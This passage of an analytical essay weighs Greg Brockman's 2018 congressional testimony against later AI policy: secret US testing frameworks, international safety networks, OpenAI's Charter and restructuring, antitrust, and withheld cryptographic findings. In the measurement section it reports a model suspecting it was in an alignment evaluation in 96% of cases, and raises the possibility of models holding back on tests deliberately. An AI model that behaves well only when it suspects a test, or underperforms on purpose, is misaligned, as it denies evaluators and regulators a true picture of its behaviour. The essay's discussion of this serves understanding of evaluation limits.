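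The public knows little about what the government measures. When officials finalised the tests in August, they said the tests would gauge the hacking ability of the most advanced American models. But a White House official gave no details of the metrics or how the government would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished more than a month later.

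The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as Allen explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In September the nonprofit narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
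- the terms on which companies take part in a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE
- the names of the framework's "trusted partners"
- the legal authority for both schemes

The administration refused to release the records, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the administration found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One of the records is the seven-page framework itself. The administration cited exemptions for classified material, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal discussion.

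Withholding the test questions is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. These risks are a much weaker reason to withhold the rules for taking part or the legal basis for them.

In June the administration also reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and without a permanent leader. Its staff now report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's independence, according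 to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Brockman had hoped that measurement would start a dialogue between government and the field. Officials may now know more about advanced models than they did in 2018, but legislators and the public cannot check what those officials know.

Much of the publicly available measurement of AI progress therefore comes from private groups. Epoch AI tracks training compute and runs benchmarks, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI test agents on freelance work, and OpenAI publishes its own *GDPval* scores. Private measurement is quick and open to criticism, but it has gaps that a government could fill. Epoch AI has to estimate the compute behind many models from outside, whereas the 2023 order would have required companies to report on the largest ones. OpenAI also has an interest in its own models scoring well.

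### Did measurement give warning?

Hacking is the best example in Brockman's favour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. Four months later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was real and about seven months ahead of trend. So a government that had read the British report knew what kind of danger was coming and roughly how fast, though it would have expected a model with Mythos's abilities later.

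Events in the United States that summer were less encouraging. In late July Anthropic and OpenAI themselves disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. According to Rozen, the White House finalised its hacking tests only days later. Officials may have had private warnings, but the tests meant to provide them systematically were not ready. The trend had been public for more than half a year by then, so the failure was mostly a failure to act on existing measurements.

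Measurement also has a technical limit that Brockman did not raise. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only when it suspects a test, which makes a good result weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

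That figure means the testers had almost no cases in which they could be sure that the model's suspicion had not affected its behaviour, though it does not show that the suspicion did affect it. Anthropic itself has said that such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

This problem affects tests of ability less. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the situation was real. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model could hold back on purpose. In 2016, Brockman told senators that general systems would need new kinds of tests because fixed datasets were a poor way to measure machines that act in the world. He was right, but more realistic tests will not solve the problem unless they convince the model that the situation is real.

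### Measurement or regulation

A political objection to Brockman's request is that it gives governments something to do instead of regulating. He came close to saying so himself in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *Greg Brockman* (2019), when he said "it's not the time for regulation, it is the time for measurement". He added that this would change at some point, though he could not predict when, and that existing regulators should already handle narrow uses such as self-driving cars. For AGI, he wanted to measure first and consider rules later, because "it's very easy to smother a budding field".

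His reply has some merit, because rules written without evidence can target the wrong thing, as the 2023 order's compute threshold partly did. Clark told Congress that if more people in government worked on measuring AI's progress and impact, more of them would know enough to write good policy.

But Brockman never said what result would show that it was time for rules. Without such a trigger, a government can keep measuring indefinitely while the technology spreads. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi, a critic of the industry, makes a similar complaint about Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic and testified for it. thezvi agrees that Anthropic should stress the need for testing but objects to using testing to reassure legislators.

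Measurement is hard to separate from regulation. Clark's first complaint in 2018 was that makers of self-driving cars would not share their figures. A government that wants such figures from an unwilling company has to compel it, which is a form of regulation. The American and British testing bodies have avoided this by relying on voluntary access, which leaves them dependent on the companies they examine.

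Three proposals in Congress would end that dependence. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None is law. All three go beyond Brockman's "no new agency", but they also rely on his premise, since a regulator can block dangerous models only if it can recognise them.

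OpenAI's leaders have grown warier of regulation. In May 2025 Sam Altman and three other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift for some of them. That August The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman was among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The group says it wants one national framework for AI instead of varying state laws, which it argues would slow innovation and help China.

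Its critics think it wants as little binding regulation as possible. They point to its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Preferring federal law to state law is consistent with Brockman's 2018 testimony. But the RAISE Act mostly requires disclosure, which would give a government some of the information he had said governments needed.

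## The call for coordination between countries and companies

Brockman wanted governments to measure AI partly because he thought it would lead them to cooperate. In his written statement, he said that a government that tracks AI has to hire people to do it, and that those people have a strong reason to talk to their foreign counterparts because they want their methods to match. He thought global standards could grow out of those talks. At the hearing, he said only that international coordination on measurement was valuable and that it would help spread safety and ethical standards.

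### Governments

Something close to this happened about six years later, in May 2024, when ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul to link national testing bodies such as the British and American AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

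The institutes then tested models together, first running the same tests on a version of Meta's Llama model to learn how to get comparable results. In later exercises, they tested models in ten languages and examined AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety" but describes almost exactly what Brockman had proposed.

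The network cannot bind anyone, and China is not a member. So it has worked best among governments that were already friendly, whereas Brockman was most worried about rivals.

Political leaders' summits on AI included China but focused less on danger over time. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within set limits. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

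Chinese and U.S. officials also talked directly in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House called the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

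The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. The two governments would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected them to discuss testing models before their release.

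Brockman was right that testing would give rival governments something to talk about, but wrong about the order. He expected technical staff to start talking and standards to follow. Instead, the Chinese and US presidents first agreed to hold talks and made testing one of the subjects.

### Dominance and an adversarial climate

In the same written statement, Brockman warned that a good outcome becomes less likely the more adversarial the climate in which AGI is created. His example was a military arms race, which would pressure a country to deploy AGI before checking that it was safe.

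At the hearing, Weber had run out of time, so he asked the three witnesses to say yes or no to whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in "a really bad spot in worldwide competitiveness." Brockman answered only "Yes," according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and Persons and Li gave the same answer.

The two statements can both be true, but they are hard to follow together as advice. Weber asked about competitiveness, and a country can suffer economically from falling behind even if an arms race harms everyone. If Chinese officials also believe that falling behind would hurt their country, each government has a reason to speed up, and its effort to stay ahead makes the climate more adversarial for both.

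Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, asked Brockman which countries led the field. He thought the United States was possibly first and would stay there as long as it kept attracting talented people from abroad. He also said countries should coordinate "on safety and ethics in particular", even while competing to build the best AI.

That works when safety measures require little sacrifice. An incident hotline takes almost nothing away from the leading country, but a rule that delays its best models might make it lose the lead. In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's repost of the Straits Times article. Brockman never told Congress what a government should do when it has to choose between safety and its lead.

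### The Charter's promises

Brockman presented OpenAI as an example of how companies should behave. He had brought a copy of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published that April, and told the subcommittees that it contained three sections, on safety, shared benefits and cooperation. His written statement correctly referred to "three of the four sections". The section he left out, "Technical Leadership", commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This section is the most likely to conflict with the others, because the need to stay ahead gives OpenAI a reason to race other developers.

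At the hearing, Brockman described the safety promise as "refusing a race to the bottom on safety in order to reach AGI first". OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, then dissolved the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change and judge that the change will not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Even so, as in a race to the bottom, the clause makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on those of its least careful rival.

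OpenAI has also held back products on safety grounds. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking capabilities at first.

The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. Shane Legg's forecast that "Minimal AGI" will probably arrive before 2028 closely resembles that trigger, though it covers the whole field and uses an easier definition of AGI. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and with Legg's company, DeepMind. It has never invoked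 the clause and can easily avoid doing so, because it decides for itself which rivals are value-aligned. No rival reached AGI first if Brockman is right that the AGI era has begun with OpenAI's own model.

Brockman also wrote that AGI projects should see themselves in "friendly competition" and come together "under one roof in some form" before anyone built such a powerful system. He hoped governments would join them. Since then the field has mostly split up. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Brockman's co-founder Ilya Sutskever started another lab in 2024. The closest any came to merging was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about combining the companies. They did not merge, and Altman returned within days.

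Companies have cooperated in looser ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body for AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The testing fits "friendly competition" quite well, but neither company gave up any control over what it built.

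### OpenAI's change of structure

In his written statement, Brockman said that the benefits of AGI should not be "locked up with any one entity". He said AGI might create as much value as "100 Microsofts or more", and he argued that beyond some point the returns should not belong only to a small group, because everyone else would have shared the risks.

Less than nine months later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Brockman and Sutskever said when they announced it that OpenAI would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The structure closely followed the written statement. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The company's operating agreement placed the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

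In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation will receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It appoints the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model for safety reasons.

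| | 2018 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | nonprofit | for-profit arm under a nonprofit | public benefit corporation under a foundation |
| Investors' returns | none | capped, at 100 times for the first investors | no cap |
| Nonprofit's share | everything | everything above the caps | about 26%, possibly more later |

OpenAI's defence starts with the cost of compute. No charity had ever raised money on the scale that the largest training runs came to require. In his testimony, Brockman had already told Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, that OpenAI's Dota 2 program had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines, and that it was unclear how a university could get access to anything similar. In later written answers, he added that institutions with structures different from OpenAI's could in principle serve humanity just as well. OpenAI also argues that its success now funds the foundation,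 which has become one of the richest charities in the world.

Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, doubt that the foundation will restrain a company whose board has almost the same members as its own. The removal of the cap is also hard to reconcile with what Brockman told Congress. Under the cap, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could have received at most $1 billion, however valuable AGI became. Now, if OpenAI were worth $100 trillion, the foundation's 26% would be worth $26 trillion, before any extra shares or dilution, and the other shareholders would own the remaining $74 trillion. The public's share would be huge, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

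OpenAI kept the Charter on its website after the restructuring, but no regulator enforces its promise to assist a rival. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to approve the change, secured a rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. The mission is one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and it is much less specific than the promise to assist a rival.

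Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, tried to undo the change in court. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying the charitable purpose he had given money for. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit structure with himself in charge, and was now trying to hurt a competitor. In May 2026, after a trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. OpenAI won, but the court did not decide whether the company had kept its promises.

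The case also made public some of Brockman's private notes. They show that in late 2017 he was reluctant to say that OpenAI was committed to remaining a nonprofit, because it might change its structure within months. He accurately introduced it to Congress as a nonprofit in June 2018 and did not promise that it would stay one. But the committee would have heard his remarks about who should own the benefits differently if it had known that OpenAI's leaders were already considering whether to keep it a nonprofit.

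### When rivals agree to slow down

Brockman did not mention that antitrust law is an obstacle to coordination between companies. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law, whatever their motive.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

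The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed on something. Executives do not break the law merely by expressing the same opinion in public, and companies may jointly ask a government to regulate them. A private deal to delay models would be much harder to defend, but "leaving time for safety" could require one if several companies were close to AGI at once. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

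Companies run less risk when a government brings them together. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI eleven days after the suit. Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits, and it leaves the industry to regulate itself, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is the closest that leading American companies and their government have come to Brockman's single roof. The accord commits the companies to checks on their models but sets no limit on how fast they may build them.

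### What is too powerful to share

Lesko also asked Brockman who was guarding AI research against spies and hackers. He answered that the field had grown out of a few academic laboratories and published almost everything. He said more powerful systems would change that, but each company was deciding for itself, and discussion of what was "too powerful and should be kept private" was only starting.

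The first well-known case came eight months later, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University researchers had already released a copy they had built in August, so withholding the full model delayed public access to such a model by about six months. OpenAI had made the decision alone, and anyone with a modest budget could undo it by building a similar model.

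Secrecy later became normal. OpenAI left the model's size and training methods out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing both safety and competition. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive mattered more.

Anthropic showed more developed judgement about what to publish in July 2026, when it released two cryptographic attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both in detail, since neither threatened any system in use.

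That autumn Anthropic and OpenAI withheld more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

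The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the first public warnings were confusing anyway, and the statements of 5 December were an attempt to calm people down. Jay Clayton, Trump's director of national intelligence, reminded the companies that they had promised in the White House accord to act responsibly.

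Brockman said in 2018 that this dialogue was just starting, and it has come a long way since GPT-2. Two fierce competitors withheld similar results at the same time and told the people who could repair the damage. But their interests happened to coincide, since both depend on internet encryption and neither could sell an attack on it. Agreeing to withhold a profitable model would be a much harder test of coordination.

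### Whether anyone can change the timeline

When Weber asked how workers could train for jobs in a field that moved so fast, Brockman replied, "I don't think we have much ability to change the timeline". He said too many people and organisations were involved, so OpenAI studied the trends and asked what would be possible and when.

By 2026 many people disagreed. The Team Human campaign was demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These proposals show that people want to change the timeline, but none has become law, so they don't show that people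 can change it.

The US government's actions so far provide better evidence. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The government also asked AI companies to pause their work on breaking encryption, though VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did.

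A government can delay particular models and perhaps a line of research. Delaying AGI itself is much harder, because other companies and countries keep working. Anthropic and OpenAI made this argument in their joint statement. They pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Even a short delay is still useful, as the NSA's warning shows, if defenders use the time to replace weak encryption.

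Brockman's claim is most plausible for a single company in 2018. If OpenAI had stopped work, it would have fallen behind while DeepMind and others carried on. The claim is less plausible for companies and governments acting together, as he was asking them to do. It also fits badly with his written advice that any AGI project should leave enough time to get safety right, because AGI would come later if every leading company took that time.

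The claim also left out OpenAI's own influence on the trend. Its decisions to train ever larger language models and to release ChatGPT led competitors to spend far more on AI. Brockman could not have known in 2018 how large that effect would be, but the Charter already committed OpenAI to being at the cutting edge, which was bound to affect how fast the field moved.
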